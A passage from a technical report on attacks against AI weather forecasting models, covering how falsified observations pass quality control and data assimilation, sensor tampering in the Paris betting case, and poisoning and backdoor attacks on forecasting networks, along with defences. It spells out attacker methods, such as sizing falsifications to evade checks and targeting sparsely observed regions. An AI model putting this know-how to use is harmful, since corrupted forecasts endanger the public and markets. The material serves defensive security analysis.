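where $x_t$ here stands for both input states. The inner maximum finds the most damaging perturbation within the budget, and training then adjusts the parameters to reduce the damage.

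Adversarial training assumes that $x_{t+1}$ is still the right answer after the perturbation. This holds for a picture of a cat with slightly altered pixels, but a slightly altered atmosphere may develop differently. Suppose the archive contains two starting states that differ only by 0.2 °C in one place, and a severe storm followed one of them but not the other. With a budget of 0.1 °C, adversarial training can move both states to the midpoint between them. The model then receives the same input with two different answers, and if it minimises squared error, it will learn to forecast the average of the two outcomes, a storm at half strength. The model is now harder to manipulate, but it no longer uses a temperature difference that determines whether the storm forms.

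Mahendran and colleagues raise this problem too. They expect adversarial training to smooth the forecasts and reduce their skill, and recommend it only for cases where small changes wrongly cause a large response. Developers would need the comparison with a physics-based model to identify those cases. They could run $G$ from each altered state and use the result as the training target, making the training pair $(x+d,\,G(x+d))$. The model would then learn to respond weakly to a perturbation only where the physics-based model does.

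That would take a great many physics-based runs, because the most damaging perturbations change as the model learns. The data-driven model would also learn the physics-based model's errors. Selz and Craig raise a similar objection to restoring the butterfly effect by training on physics-based simulations. They argue that the network would learn to imitate a conventional model rather than the real atmosphere.

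### Checking against a physics-based forecast

ECMWF and NOAA already run both data-driven and physics-based models, so they can compare the forecasts every day with little extra effort. Whether the comparison reveals an attack depends on where the false data entered and on whether the perturbation exploits the model or the atmosphere.

| False data enter through | Perturbation exploits | Physics-based forecast |
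|---|---|---|
| The shared analysis | An error in the data-driven model | Roughly correct, so the forecasts disagree |
| The shared analysis | A real instability | Also wrong, so the forecasts may agree |
| The data-driven model's input only | Either | Correct, so the forecasts disagree |

A centre that consults the physics-based forecast only after the data-driven model raises an alarm will miss events that an attacker has suppressed, such as a hurricane hidden from AIFS, because they raise no alarm. The centre also has to investigate storms that appear only in the physics-based forecast. A company or small weather service that runs only a data-driven model cannot do this unless it gets a physics-based forecast from somewhere else.

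Disagreement is also common without any attack. Hassanzadeh and colleagues list failure to forecast unprecedented extremes as a known weakness of data-driven models, so if a record-breaking storm appears only in the physics-based forecast, the data-driven model may have missed it for this reason. Selz and Craig suspect that small errors matter more than usual in rare situations such as heavy thunderstorms over a continent or a tropical cyclone turning into a mid-latitude storm. Forecasts are then likely to diverge even without an attack, which would make a real one somewhat harder to detect.

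Suppose the two models disagree about a severe gale at a port on one day in a hundred for natural reasons, and an attacker strikes once in ten years. In that time, forecasters would see about 36 natural disagreements and one caused by the attack, so they would have good reason to treat any single disagreement as ordinary forecast error.

ECMWF could learn more than it can from the disagreement alone by rerunning AIFS from NOAA's analysis, which takes little compute because the model is data-driven. If the gale disappears, something in ECMWF's analysis or in the fields derived from it produced the gale, and technicians can search there for the cause. This would not prove an attack, because the two analyses also differ for reasons unrelated to tampering. If the gale remains, tampering inside ECMWF's computers is an unlikely explanation, but a falsified measurement could still have reached both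 centres, since they use many of the same satellites.

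## From a false observation to the model's input

The attacks described so far change the finished starting state, but most real attackers could change only some of the observations used to produce it. Imgrund and colleagues acknowledge this gap in their attack on GenCast, but reply that their perturbation only adds noise and that its size limit is conservative. Their reply addresses the size of the changes, but not whether false observations could still produce the right pattern of changes after a forecasting centre has checked them and combined them with its other data.

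### Checks on each reading

A centre first tests each reading with hand-written rules. Imgrund and colleagues describe rules that check whether a reading fits with earlier and nearby ones, and rules that check whether it is reasonably close to the best available estimate. A temperature reading of 60 °C fails immediately. A reading that jumps by 10 °C from the previous one while nearby thermometers stay level will probably fail too.

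The best available estimate is usually the background, the short earlier forecast. Since the background and the reading both contain errors, a sensible rule allows for both and rejects a reading $y$ if

$$|y-x_b| > c\,\sqrt{\sigma_b^2+\sigma_o^2}.$$

Here $x_b$ is the background value at the instrument, $\sigma_b^2$ and $\sigma_o^2$ are the error variances of the background and the instrument, and $c$ sets how strict the check is. Imgrund and colleagues note that observation error is typically larger than background error, so suppose the error variance is 1 °C² for the background and 2 °C² for a thermometer. The thermometer reading and the background then normally differ by about 1.7 °C, and with $c=3$ the centre accepts any reading within 5.2 °C of the background.

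Centres also keep a blacklist of instruments that have been unreliable for some time, and ignore their readings until the instruments improve. A blacklist doesn't stop false readings from an instrument that was reliable until today. It is more useful against tampering that lasts for weeks, because a centre that compares an instrument with the background every day can detect an offset too small to notice in a single reading.

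### How far one false reading moves the analysis

A reading that passes these checks goes into data assimilation. At a single grid point with one thermometer, the analysis is

$$x_a = x_b + w\,(y-x_b), \qquad w=\frac{\sigma_b^2}{\sigma_b^2+\sigma_o^2}.$$

Suppose the true temperature and the background are both 10 °C and the thermometer falsely reads 13 °C. With the variances above, the weight $w$ is 1/3 and the analysis is 11 °C, so assimilation removes two thirds of the 3 °C error.

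Other instruments reduce it further. If $n$ thermometers with the same error variance stand near the grid point, each has the weight

$$w_n=\frac{1/\sigma_o^2}{1/\sigma_b^2+n/\sigma_o^2}.$$

With four correct thermometers beside the false one, each thermometer has a weight of 1/7 and the analysis is 10.43 °C. With nineteen correct ones, each has a weight of 1/22 and the analysis is 10.14 °C.

This gives little protection against an attack like the one on GenCast, which needed only a very small perturbation. If that perturbation was about 4% of the background error, as the published results suggest, the attacker has to shift this grid point by only 0.04 °C. To do that, one false thermometer among twenty would have to be wrong by 0.88 °C, which is less than its ordinary error of 1.4 °C, so a check on single readings would not catch it.

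Neighbouring instruments also help only if they are correct. An attacker who falsifies all five thermometers by the same amount moves the analysis by 5/7 of that amount instead of 1/7, and comparing neighbours does not reveal the error. Small, coordinated changes to many instruments are therefore more dangerous than one large change, though the attacker needs access to many more places.

### Which patterns survive assimilation

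Shifting one grid point is easy, but an attack needs a particular pattern of changes over the whole map. For small changes, the effect of false observations on the analysis is

$$d = K e, \qquad K = BH^T\big(HBH^T+R\big)^{-1},$$

where $e$ lists the false change to each observation and $d$ is the resulting change to the analysis. $B$ and $R$ describe the expected errors of the background and the observations, as before, and $H$ is now a matrix that approximates the conversion from the grid to the instruments' readings. The attacker can choose only the entries of $e$ that belong to instruments under their control. All the others are zero.

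The matrix $B$ also describes how background errors at different places are correlated. If yesterday's forecast was too cold at one grid point, it was probably too cold at the next one too, so assimilation spreads a correction to both. Suppose two neighbouring grid points have one thermometer each, and their background errors have a correlation of 0.8. To raise both points by 0.1 °C, the attacker has to falsify both readings by 0.21 °C. To raise one and lower the other by 0.1 °C, the attacker has to falsify the readings by 1.1 °C in opposite directions, about five times as much.

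Assimilation therefore lets smooth patterns through and suppresses fine ones. This works against a method like FABLE, whose penalty is smallest for patterns that alternate from cell to cell. It may matter less for the GenCast attack if that attack's perturbations are smoother.

Satellites observe a wider area than thermometers, so Imgrund and colleagues do not regard perturbations that cover the whole globe as an obstacle. But falsifying a satellite's readings would not let an attacker set every variable at the grid points it passes over. Many weather satellites measure radiation from a deep layer of air, so one reading reflects the temperature and humidity of many levels at once. The attack on GenCast chose each value at each level separately, including the winds, and a single satellite's readings could reproduce only part of such a pattern.

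An attacker who knows $K$ can take all this into account from the start and search for the false observations directly:

$$\min_e\; A\big(F_\theta(x_a+Ke)\big) \quad\text{with}\quad \nabla_e A = K^T\,\nabla_x A.$$

Forecasting centres compute much the same gradient to estimate how much each instrument improves the forecast. The attacker needs a good estimate of $B$, $R$ and the list of instruments in use, none of which comes with the published parameters of AIFS. The other instruments' readings are not needed, because in this approximation $K$ depends only on the instruments' locations and the weight the centre gives them.

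To measure how much of the attack would remain, a researcher could compute the most effective false readings for one satellite, put them through quality control and 4D-Var with all the genuine data, and run AIFS from the analyses made with and without them. If the forecast changed nearly as much as it does when the attacker edits the grid directly, assimilation would offer little protection.

### Tampering that has to continue

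Centres replace their forecasts every few hours. If an attacker alters an AIFS forecast two days before a target time, the centre will issue seven newer forecasts before then, each based on fresh observations. If a false storm appears in the altered forecast but not in the next one, forecasters will probably treat it as an error. Imgrund and colleagues therefore expect that an attacker would have to keep manipulating the forecasts long enough for people to act on them.

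The attack gets harder as the target time approaches. A small change has less time to grow, so later forecasts need larger changes. The sensitive pattern also moves with the weather, so the attacker has to recalculate it for each forecast. By the last few hours, a false hurricane would have to be visible in the analysis, with no strong winds to support it. These difficulties matter a good deal to someone who wants a city to evacuate or stay where it is, but a trader who needs the market to move only once can ignore them.

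Imgrund and colleagues also suggest that an attacker could spread smaller perturbations over a longer period, because the background carries errors from one analysis into the next. They say this might be more effective and harder to detect, but leave it to future work.

The one-point example gives a sense of the size of this effect. Suppose the true temperature stays at 10 °C, the false thermometer reads 13 °C every time, and the short forecast carries the previous error forward unchanged. If $W$ is the combined weight of all the thermometers and $w$ the weight of the false one, the error in the analysis after round $k$ is

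$$d_{k}=(1-W)\,d_{k-1}+w\cdot 3\ \text{°C}.$$

| Round of assimilation | False thermometer alone | With four correct thermometers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 °C | 0.43 °C |
| 2 | 1.67 °C | 0.55 °C |
| 3 | 2.11 °C | 0.59 °C |
| After many rounds | 3.00 °C | 0.60 °C |

In a well-observed area, repeating the false reading raises the analysis error by at most 40%. Where the false instrument is the only one, the analysis eventually contains the whole error. The reading also passes the background check more easily there, because its gap from the background shrinks from 3 °C to 2 °C to 1.3 °C and eventually to zero. An attacker would therefore prefer places with few other instruments, such as remote oceans, if small changes there can affect the target.

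Two things could make the attack fail. First, centres estimate and remove slowly changing offsets in satellite data, so they may partly remove a constant falsification as if it were an instrument fault. Second, the background at ECMWF comes from the physics-based model. If the perturbation exploits an error that only the data-driven model makes, the physics-based short forecast will not amplify it between rounds, and correct observations will gradually reduce it. A real atmospheric instability would grow in the background too, so the attacker would have to add less each time.

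### The temperature spikes at Charles de Gaulle airport

A suspected case of instrument tampering in April 2026 involved Polymarket, a prediction market. Polymarket settled bets on the day's highest temperature in Paris using readings from a single station at Charles de Gaulle airport, which belongs to the French weather service, Météo-France.

Temperature spikes on 6 and 15 April each set the maximum for the day. On the evening of 6 April, the reading rose by 4 °C in twelve minutes, according to Euronews (2026), and then fell back. News reports put the peak between 21 and 22.5 °C. The Straits Times' *France probes weather data glitch after surge in Polymarket bets* reports that on 15 April the temperature had reached 18.8 °C in the late afternoon and was already falling when it jumped from 16.9 to 21.9 °C in twelve minutes. Humidity dropped abruptly at about the same time, as it would if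 someone had warmed the air around the sensor.

The Straits Times puts the total bet over the two days at about $1.4 million, with more than double the usual volume for Paris on each day. *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets* (Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim, 2026) reports winnings of $14,000 on the first day and $20,000 on the second, though other reports give different sums. Ta Nea's *Polymarket* (2026), a Greek newspaper article based on reporting by the French broadcaster BFMTV, adds that the first winning account was a few days old. It also cites the analysis firm Bubblemaps, which found that one trader bet against the expected outcome shortly before the second spike and earned 180 times the stake.

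Infoclimat, a French climate association, and the meteorologist Ruben Hallali both reported the readings to Météo-France. Infoclimat members noticed that the official maximum for 6 April was 22 °C although the afternoon had averaged 18 °C. They first suspected a drifting sensor or a maintenance problem, according to Digi24's *Pariuri suspecte câștigate pe starea vremii*. Hallali had set his phone to warn him of extreme temperature changes, according to Antena 3's *Anchetă în Franța*, which cites a New York Times report. He was watching this station because his company certifies insurance policies that pay out when the weather meets set conditions.

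Météo-France technicians examined the data and inspected the station. The agency then filed a complaint with the airport police for tampering with an automated data processing system. It told DL News, a cryptocurrency news site, that it based the complaint on "physical findings regarding one of our instruments" as well as the sensor data. It has not said publicly what the findings were.

Hallali and another meteorologist, Paul Marquis, think someone probably held a heat source near the sensor. Euronews calls the popular hairdryer theory an unverified online rumour. Omni's *Experter varnar*, a Swedish summary of the MIT Technology Review op-ed *The risk of weather data sabotage is rising*, mentions a lighter as another possibility. Clubic's *L’arnaque la plus improbable de 2026* (2026), which draws on reporting by Le Monde, describes a station behind a low fence beside a public road, with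 no camera pointed at it. Police had made no arrest when the Clubic article appeared in late April, and none of these reports contains an official finding on the cause. Polymarket switched to a station at Le Bourget airport on 19 April but did not reverse the payouts, according to Ta Nea.

If someone did tamper with the sensor, they altered a station reading that was used to settle bets. The case shows that people will bet money on a single instrument, and probably that some will interfere with one, but it is not evidence that anyone has altered an AI forecast. The reading also had more serious uses, since airports use temperature to calculate take-off distances and climb rates and to decide whether aircraft need de-icing, according to Antena 3.

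The bettors had an easier task than someone attacking a forecast, because Polymarket took the station's reading as the result. In the one-point example, a reading 5 °C too high would narrowly pass the background check, but beside four correct thermometers it would move the analysis by only 0.7 °C. A check for consistency over time or between stations might well have rejected it first, since no neighbouring station recorded such a jump. Hallali's alert worked because of the same mismatch, and he and Infoclimat would have had little reason to notice a false reading of half a degree.

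### Forecasting directly from observations

Direct-observation models skip data assimilation, so they would lose part of this protection. ECMWF is developing one in a research project called AI-DOP. Its network is similar in design to AIFS, as Mahendran and colleagues explain, but it takes instrument measurements as input, including the radiation that satellites record. Aardvark, a research model published in *Nature* in 2025, also uses a single learned system to produce forecasts from observations.

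For an attacker, such a model makes the calculation simpler. If $g_\theta$ turns the observations $o$ into a forecast, the search becomes

$$\min_e\; A\big(g_\theta(o+e)\big) \quad\text{with}\quad e_i=0 \text{ for every observation the attacker cannot change.}$$

The matrix $K$ no longer appears, so the attacker needs no estimate of the centre's assimilation system. Ordinary machine-learning software computes the gradient with respect to each observation. Imgrund and colleagues expect that this would let attackers apply the same attack directly to the observations. The attack would still require access to the model's parameters, so its feasibility depends largely on whether ECMWF publishes an operational version, as it did with AIFS.

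The same gradient has a legitimate use. Mahendran and colleagues look forward to methods that measure how much specific observations reduce forecast error, which would help decide which instruments are worth paying for. An attacker could use the same measurements to choose which instrument's data to falsify. Mahendran and colleagues also make the more general point that explanations of a model's behaviour can help people manipulate it.

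However, a direct-observation model would not give every reading full weight. Its training data contain ordinary instrument errors, so it should learn to rely on several instruments where they overlap, much as assimilation does. But engineers can inspect the formula that sets the weights in assimilation, whereas a network learns its weights from data whose errors nobody designed to mislead it. It may handle random errors very well and still respond strongly to a particular combination of small errors.

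A centre could also keep checking individual readings before they reach the network. To compare them with the background, it would need a separate short forecast, which it could take from its physics-based system for as long as it runs one.

The attacker would be worse off in one respect against a model that starts afresh from the latest observations, because such a model has no background to carry an old error forward. Once the false readings are too old to be part of its input, they no longer affect its forecasts, so the slow build-up in the one-point example cannot happen.

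### Monitoring the input

Mahendran and colleagues recommend continuously monitoring the data that go into a forecast. They concede that some attacks could evade this monitoring, but argue that it still limits what attackers can do. Their suggestions include searching for outliers and missing values, and checking whether the whole state is physically plausible given earlier states and whether individual stations' readings are plausible given their surroundings.

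They also suggest statistical tests for a shift in the distribution of the data, such as the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which finds the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of two sets of values. This test would do badly against the attack on GenCast. Suppose a centre applies it to the errors of one variable at 65,160 grid points, and an attacker adds noise of 4% of the background error. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the gap is about 0.0002, but the test only detects gaps of about 0.005 or more. Like the chi-square test, it also doesn't take into account where the changes are.

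Comparisons between instruments seem more promising. The European satellites Metop-B and Metop-C carry the same types of instrument and observe the same regions at different times. If their data differed in the places that most affect a hurricane forecast, a centre would have reason to look more closely. An attacker could avoid this by falsifying data from both satellites, but might control only one of them.

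A centre can also use the gradient $K^T\nabla_x A$, with $A$ now standing for the strength of the forecast storm, to estimate which instruments are responsible for an alarming forecast. If one satellite accounts for most of the storm and the other hundred or so contribute almost nothing, the centre can repeat the assimilation without that satellite. A new, very accurate instrument could produce the same result without any falsified data, particularly over an ocean where no other instrument observed the developing storm. The result would therefore justify an investigation, but the centre should not discard the data automatically.

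For military and other safety-critical uses, Imgrund and colleagues propose the more drastic measure of accepting observations only from trusted sources. They expect this to make forecasts less accurate, and point out that an attacker could still compromise a trusted source unnoticed. Using fewer sources gives an attacker fewer sources to compromise, but it also gives each remaining source more influence. In the one-point example, if a centre drops four of its five thermometers, the weight of the remaining one rises from 1/7 to 1/3.

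Protecting the data on their way to the model avoids this trade-off. Mahendran and colleagues list access management, encrypted processing of satellite data and the division of ECMWF's network into separate security zones. These measures work against outsiders but do not help if the satellite's own operator supplies the false readings.

### Combining different models

Running GenCast repeatedly from one falsified state offered little protection. Mahendran and colleagues suggest that combining different models might do better. If a perturbation distorts the forecasts of only some models, the wider spread may at least indicate low confidence.

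An attacker who can download all the models will search for one perturbation that works on all of them:

$$\min_{d}\;\sum_{m} A\big(F_m(x+d)\big) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \|d\|\le\varepsilon.$$

How much harder this is depends on how much the models' weaknesses overlap. In the best case for the defender, the models are sensitive to different, non-overlapping patterns, so the attacker has to divide the perturbation among them. If the models are equally sensitive and respond in proportion to the change, misleading $k$ of them takes a perturbation $\sqrt{k}$ times as large as misleading one. Misleading a majority of ten models, or six, would take a perturbation 2.4 times as large. For the GenCast attack, that means about 10% of the background error instead of 4%.

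So even an ideal ensemble makes an attack only moderately harder, and real ensembles fall short of that ideal. Most data-driven weather models learned from ERA5 and may share its errors, and any instability in the real atmosphere affects all good models alike. ECMWF will also have fewer different models to compare because it decided to stop its experimental runs of outside models. NOAA's hybrid ensemble is better placed because some of its members are physics-based, although all its members depend on many of the same observations.

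Varying the data may work better against an attacker who controls a single satellite. A centre could make a hundred forecasts, each leaving out a different satellite's readings. If a hurricane appears in every forecast except the one without a particular satellite, that satellite's data need checking. With physics-based assimilation, a hundred separate analyses would take far too much computing. A direct-observation model could make the forecasts with little computing, provided it still forecasts well when an instrument is missing, which it has to do anyway because instruments fail.

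## Poisoning the training data

A false observation can do lasting damage if a forecasting centre later trains a model on an analysis that includes it. An attacker who poisons training data may want to make the model worse everywhere, give it a consistent error in one region or variable, or plant a backdoor.

### What a model learns from false examples

Each training pair again consists of an input $u$ and an answer $v$, the state that followed. A model that minimises squared error learns to forecast the average answer for inputs that it cannot tell apart. If a share $s$ of those answers is false, it learns approximately

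$$f_\theta(u)\approx(1-s)\,v+s\,v',$$

where $v'$ is the average false answer.

To lower skill everywhere, the attacker alters answers throughout the training data. Random errors have little effect because they mostly cancel in the average, so the attacker has to make the errors systematic. Suppose the temperature rises by 3 °C after a certain kind of input, and the attacker changes this to a fall of 3 °C in a tenth of those pairs. The model then forecasts a rise of $0.9\times3-0.1\times3=2.4$ °C, which is 20% too small.

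To create a steady bias, the attacker shifts the target values in the training data in one direction, and only at the chosen grid points. If a tenth of the target values for Paris are 2 °C too low, forecasts for Paris become 0.2 °C too cold. A centre that compares its past forecasts with measurements would probably notice a larger bias and correct for it.

To plant a backdoor, the attacker adds the trigger to $u$ and the false weather to $v$. The model can then distinguish the false pairs from all others, as in the earlier example with two parameters. The share $s$ is close to 1 for inputs with the trigger and close to 0 for the rest.

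A steady bias is harder to produce than the formula suggests, because each state in a weather archive is the answer in one training pair and part of the input in two others. If an attacker makes every state 2 °C colder, the inputs and answers shift together, and the model still learns nearly the right change from one state to the next. To produce the bias, the attacker has to alter the answers but not the inputs, which requires access to the training software as well as the archive. A backdoor avoids this problem because the attacker can write the trigger into some states and the false weather into the states that follow.

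### Joint training on a European reanalysis

Chichifoi, Merizzi and Colajanni (2025), in *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on Federated Learning for Temperature Forecasting*, poisoned a weather model that several participants train together. In joint training, also called federated learning, each participant (or client) keeps its data to itself. A central server sends the current model to all clients, each client trains it further on its own data, and the server averages the parameters they send back:

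$$\theta_{\text{new}}=\sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\,\theta_k.$$

Here $\theta_k$ are the parameters from client $k$, $n_k is the number of training examples that client has, and $n$ is the total across clients. The server then sends the averaged model to the clients for another round. It never receives the clients' data, so it cannot check the data for false values.

Chichifoi and colleagues simulated nine clients with data from CERRA, a regional reanalysis for Europe with a grid spacing of 5.5 km. They divided an area into nine square tiles, each about 350 km across, and gave one to each client. The data are temperatures two metres above the ground, every three hours from 2015 to 2020. A small neural network forecasts the temperature map three hours ahead from the current map and the one three hours earlier. Training took ten rounds according to the paper's results section, but five according to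 its method section.

In the bias attack, a malicious client trains towards answers that are too cold. It minimises

$$\big\|f_\theta(u)-(v-\beta)\big\|^2 \quad\text{with}\quad \beta=2\ \text{K},$$

where K stands for kelvin (a difference of 1 K equals 1 °C). The inputs stay genuine, which the client can easily arrange because it runs its own training. Chichifoi and colleagues suggest that someone could use such an attack to hide a warming trend.

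The patch attack adds a hot square to the answers:

$$v'=v+M\odot h.$$

The mask $M$ is 1 inside the square and 0 elsewhere, $h$ holds the added heat, and $\odot$ is pointwise multiplication. The square always covers the top left 20 by 20 points of a 64 by 64 tile, and its temperature is always 45 °C, the maximum on the data's scale. Anyone who looked at the data would spot the square at once, but in joint training only the malicious client can see that data.

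The table gives results for attacks that began in the first round. The mean squared error is in K², and the mean bias applies to plain averaging. The last column shows the error with a defence called the trimmed mean.

| Attack | Malicious clients | Mean bias | Error, plain averaging | Error, trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 of 9 | −0.04 K | 4.12 | 4.39 |
| Bias | 1 of 9 | −1.88 K | 7.74 | 4.68 |
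| Bias | 3 of 9 | −2.08 K | 8.60 | 4.30 |
| Bias | 5 of 9 | −2.09 K | 8.25 | 4.35 |
| Patch | 1 of 9 | +0.39 K | 4.27 | 15.81 |
| Patch | 3 of 9 | +0.18 K | 4.74 | 33.35 |
| Patch | 5 of 9 | +1.11 K | 22.17 | 22.42 |

With plain averaging, a single malicious client was enough for the bias attack to succeed. The shift was up to −1.7 K according to the paper's abstract, but in the detailed results it was −1.88 K for an attack from the first round and −1.75 K for one that began halfway through training. The patch attack had little effect until five of the nine clients took part. It then raised the error more than fivefold and produced regional anomalies above +3.5 K.

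The patch results make sense, because honest clients outweigh a malicious minority in the average. The bias results are harder to explain. A uniform shift requires changing only one parameter, the constant that the network's last layer adds to every point. If eight honest clients return 0 K for this constant and the malicious one returns −2 K, the average is −0.22 K. Chichifoi and colleagues argue that a persistent bias eventually dominates the model through repeated averaging. But the honest clients pull the constant back in every round, so in this simple picture the shift never exceeds 0.22 K, less than an eighth of the reported shift.

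The malicious client may have changed other parameters much more than the honest clients did, or the experiment may contain an error. At least one published number looks wrong. For the single-client bias attack that began halfway through, the paper lists the same error scores as for the corresponding patch attack, including a mean squared error of 4.46. A shift of 1.75 K alone accounts for 3.05 of that, so the remaining error would be far smaller than the clean model's. The code is public, so other researchers can check whether one client in nine has so much influence.

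### Discarding extreme updates

The trimmed mean is meant to limit the influence of any single client. For each parameter, the server sorts the nine values it receives, discards the highest and lowest 20%, and averages the rest. Since 20% of nine is 1.8, it discards one or two values at each end. If the honest clients return constants between −0.1 and 0.1 K and one malicious client returns −2 K, the server discards the −2 K value.

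According to the abstract, the bias attack then raised the error by only 2–13%, whereas the patch attack raised it by 281–603%. Relative to the clean model with plain averaging, the published errors are 4–14% and 283–709% higher. Chichifoi and colleagues attribute the difference to the kind of update each attack produces. A uniform cold bias pushes certain parameters well outside the normal range. A hot patch changes the parameters in ways that resemble natural differences between regions, such as those between a model trained on a coast and one trained in the mountains. The server may therefore keep the malicious values and discard honest ones.

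This explanation fits one biased client but not five. If five of nine clients return −2 K, the server discards at most two of them, and the average of the rest is still below −1 K. Yet the published error with five biased clients is almost the same as with none. The explanation also doesn't show why a single patch client does far more damage with the trimmed mean than without it. Even if the client's values always survive the trimming, its weight rises from 1/9 to at most 1/5, which should not nearly quadruple the error. Each figure seems to come from a single training run, so readers cannot tell how much the figures would vary by chance.

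An older paper, *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (2019), reports more regular results for a simple classifier. Poisoned data raised the error rate from 10% to 15% under plain averaging and from 12% to 13% with the trimmed mean. Malicious clients that sent false parameters raised it to as much as 69% under plain averaging and 32% with the trimmed mean. In joint training, an attacker can therefore do more damage by sending false parameters than by poisoning data, and the trimmed mean reduces that damage but does not prevent it.

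### The distance to a global model

ECMWF and NOAA do not train their operational models in this way. The global models are trained on archives that one organisation holds in one place. Chichifoi and colleagues cite research on joint training for rainfall nowcasts, wind power and wildfire detection, where the data are scattered among institutions that may not want to share them.

A malicious client in the CERRA experiment controls a ninth of the training data from the start. To control the same share of the ERA5 data used for AIFS, an attacker would have to alter about 7,100 of 64,000 states, or nearly five years of weather. A ninth of the operational analyses from 2018 to 2024 that ECMWF used for fine-tuning is about nine months of data. Other users of ERA5 could find the changes by comparing their copies, but nobody else has a copy of a client's private data.

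The models also differ greatly. The CERRA network forecasts one variable for a single three-hour step, and its typical error is 2 K even without an attack. AIFS forecasts temperature together with wind, pressure and humidity. If an attacker falsified only the temperatures, the other variables would still contain information about the true state, and AIFS might learn to rely on them. Or it might learn the false relation between temperature and wind. The CERRA experiment cannot show which would happen.

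None of the poisoning experiments described here was run on a global weather model. They therefore do not test the view of Mahendran and colleagues, who consider poisoning such a model impractical because access is hard to get and the poisoning is easy to detect. The experiments do show what poisoning can do to smaller forecasting models once the attacker has access.

### Backdoors in forecasting models

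Most research on backdoors concerns classifiers, where the attacker wants a wrong label. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *BACKTIME*, planted what they describe as the first backdoor in models that forecast several related time series at once, such as the traffic at hundreds of road sensors. The models read the past 12 time steps and forecast the next 12. At each chosen time $t$, the attacker overwrites four steps of the record with a trigger $g$ and the next seven with a false pattern $r$:

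$$X_{t-4},\dots,X_{t-1}\leftarrow X_{t-5}+g, \qquad X_t,\dots,X_{t+6}\leftarrow X_{t-5}+r.$$

The trigger and the false pattern both start from $X_{t-5}$, the last genuine value, so the record has no obvious jump. The attacker alters 30% of the variables this way. After training, the model forecasts the false pattern when its input contains the trigger.

Lin and colleagues found that the attack works best at times that a clean model forecasts badly. In a weather archive, these would probably include rapidly developing storms, which an attacker might want to falsify anyway. The attacker trains a second neural network to compute the trigger, using a substitute forecasting model, and so does not need to know which model the victim will use.

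One of the five test datasets contains weather measurements, apparently from a single station in Jena, Germany. With clean training, the forecasts were on average 94.4 units away from the attacker's target pattern. After the attack, they were 15.5 units away when the trigger was present, and forecasts from clean inputs were no worse than before. The units mix several weather variables, so the distances are meaningful only relative to each other. An unoptimised random trigger reduced the distance to 23.8, so an attacker may not need a sophisticated method.

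Lin and colleagues kept the false patterns small, limiting the trigger to 0.2 standard deviations of each variable and the pattern to 0.4. If the temperature at a station has a standard deviation of 8 °C, the pattern can change it by at most 3.2 °C. A false hurricane would need far larger changes in wind and pressure, which would be easier to find in the archive.

In BACKTIME, the false pattern always begins immediately after the trigger. An attacker who wants a false storm on the fifth day of a forecast needs the pattern to start later. *Beyond Immediate Activation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) encodes the delay in the trigger, so that the pattern can begin at a chosen later step and at different steps for different variables. On the weather data, the poisoned forecasts came within about 3.5 units of the pattern, compared with 23.2 for BACKTIME in the same test. The forecasts still covered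 only 12 steps.

Xiang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *BadTime*, extended the false pattern to forecasts of up to 720 steps. They assume that the victim hires an outside company to train the model and that the attacker controls this company. The attacker can then change the loss function as well as the data:

$$L_{\text{clean}}+\alpha L_{\text{target}}+L_{\text{other}}.$$

The first term preserves the forecasts from clean inputs. The second pulls forecasts of the chosen variables towards the false pattern when the trigger is present, and the third keeps forecasts of all other variables correct. By adjusting $\alpha$, the attacker can make a few poisoned examples count as much as thousands of clean ones. Across 42 combinations of models and datasets, the forecasts' average distance from the false pattern was 57% smaller than with BACKTIME, and forecasts from clean inputs got less than 1%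 worse on average.

Xiang and colleagues also choose to poison some examples that already resemble the false pattern, so the model learns the association easily, and others that look as different from it as possible. Without the second group, the model could attribute the false pattern to the ordinary features of the input and ignore the trigger.

All these models forecast the whole period at once, whereas AIFS advances six hours at a time and takes only two states as input at each step. A backdoored AIFS could produce the false weather in the first six hours, but a forecaster might notice that it contradicts the analysis. To produce a storm later in the forecast, the model would have to reproduce some form of the trigger in its own output, so that the trigger would also activate the backdoor at the next step. An attacker could train the model to do this by placing a sequence of altered states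 in the archive, but each additional step increases the risk that the trigger fades. None of the studies tests this.

The attacker also has to deliver the trigger at forecast time. With AIFS, the trigger would have to survive data assimilation, which suppresses fine patterns, unless the attacker wrote it directly into the model's input. With a direct-observation model, a trigger from a single instrument might be enough. *Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics* (2026) describes a backdoor of this kind in jointly trained models that predict how long an engine will last. The trigger is an abnormally low reading from one temperature sensor. The model already relies heavily on this sensor to detect faults, so it treats the false reading as a meaningful signal.

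### Finding and removing a backdoor

Standard anomaly detectors scored only about 0.50 to 0.65 at finding the changes that BACKTIME made to the training data, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Xiang and colleagues report similar scores for inputs containing their trigger, which they build from real segments of the data. These detectors do not use physics, but a centre could also check whether each temperature in a weather archive fits the wind and pressure around it.

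*TimeGuard* (Nguyen, Liang and colleagues, 2026) adapted 13 existing defences from classification to forecasting, and most of them failed. Some filter out poisoned examples, but when the attacker alters only 30% of the variables, the unaltered ones mask the difference between poisoned and clean examples. Others flag examples that the model learns unusually fast, but in forecasting the model soon fits poisoned and clean examples about equally well.

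Four defences helped somewhat, and all four need data that the defender knows to be clean. Three repair the finished model by training it further on these data. Xiang and colleagues found that such fine-tuning removed their backdoor almost completely, but only when it used half of the training data. ECMWF's practice of fine-tuning on recent analyses might therefore weaken a backdoor planted in ERA5, if the recent analyses are clean. But that phase is short, and it would not weaken a backdoor planted in the recent analyses.

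TimeGuard, the new defence by Nguyen and colleagues, does not need clean data. It assesses each variable separately, starts training on the parts of the record that look most reliable, and gradually adds more. On traffic data poisoned with BACKTIME, it increased the distance between the triggered forecast and the attacker's pattern from 14.2 to 39.3 units, while the best older defence increased it to 22.4. Errors on clean inputs rose by about 3%. A forecast can be far from the attacker's pattern and still be wrong, so a forecasting centre would also want to know how close the triggered forecasts are to the weather that occurred.

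### Forecasts for electricity grids

Grid operators use forecasts of wind and solar power to decide which power stations to run, so an attacker could use a false forecast to make money or cause damage. *Mind the Intention* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) presents GridTroj, a backdoor attack on forecasts for local electricity grids. Earlier attacks were designed to bring the forecast as close as possible to a pattern the attacker had drawn by hand, whereas GridTroj searches for the pattern that does the most damage to the grid.

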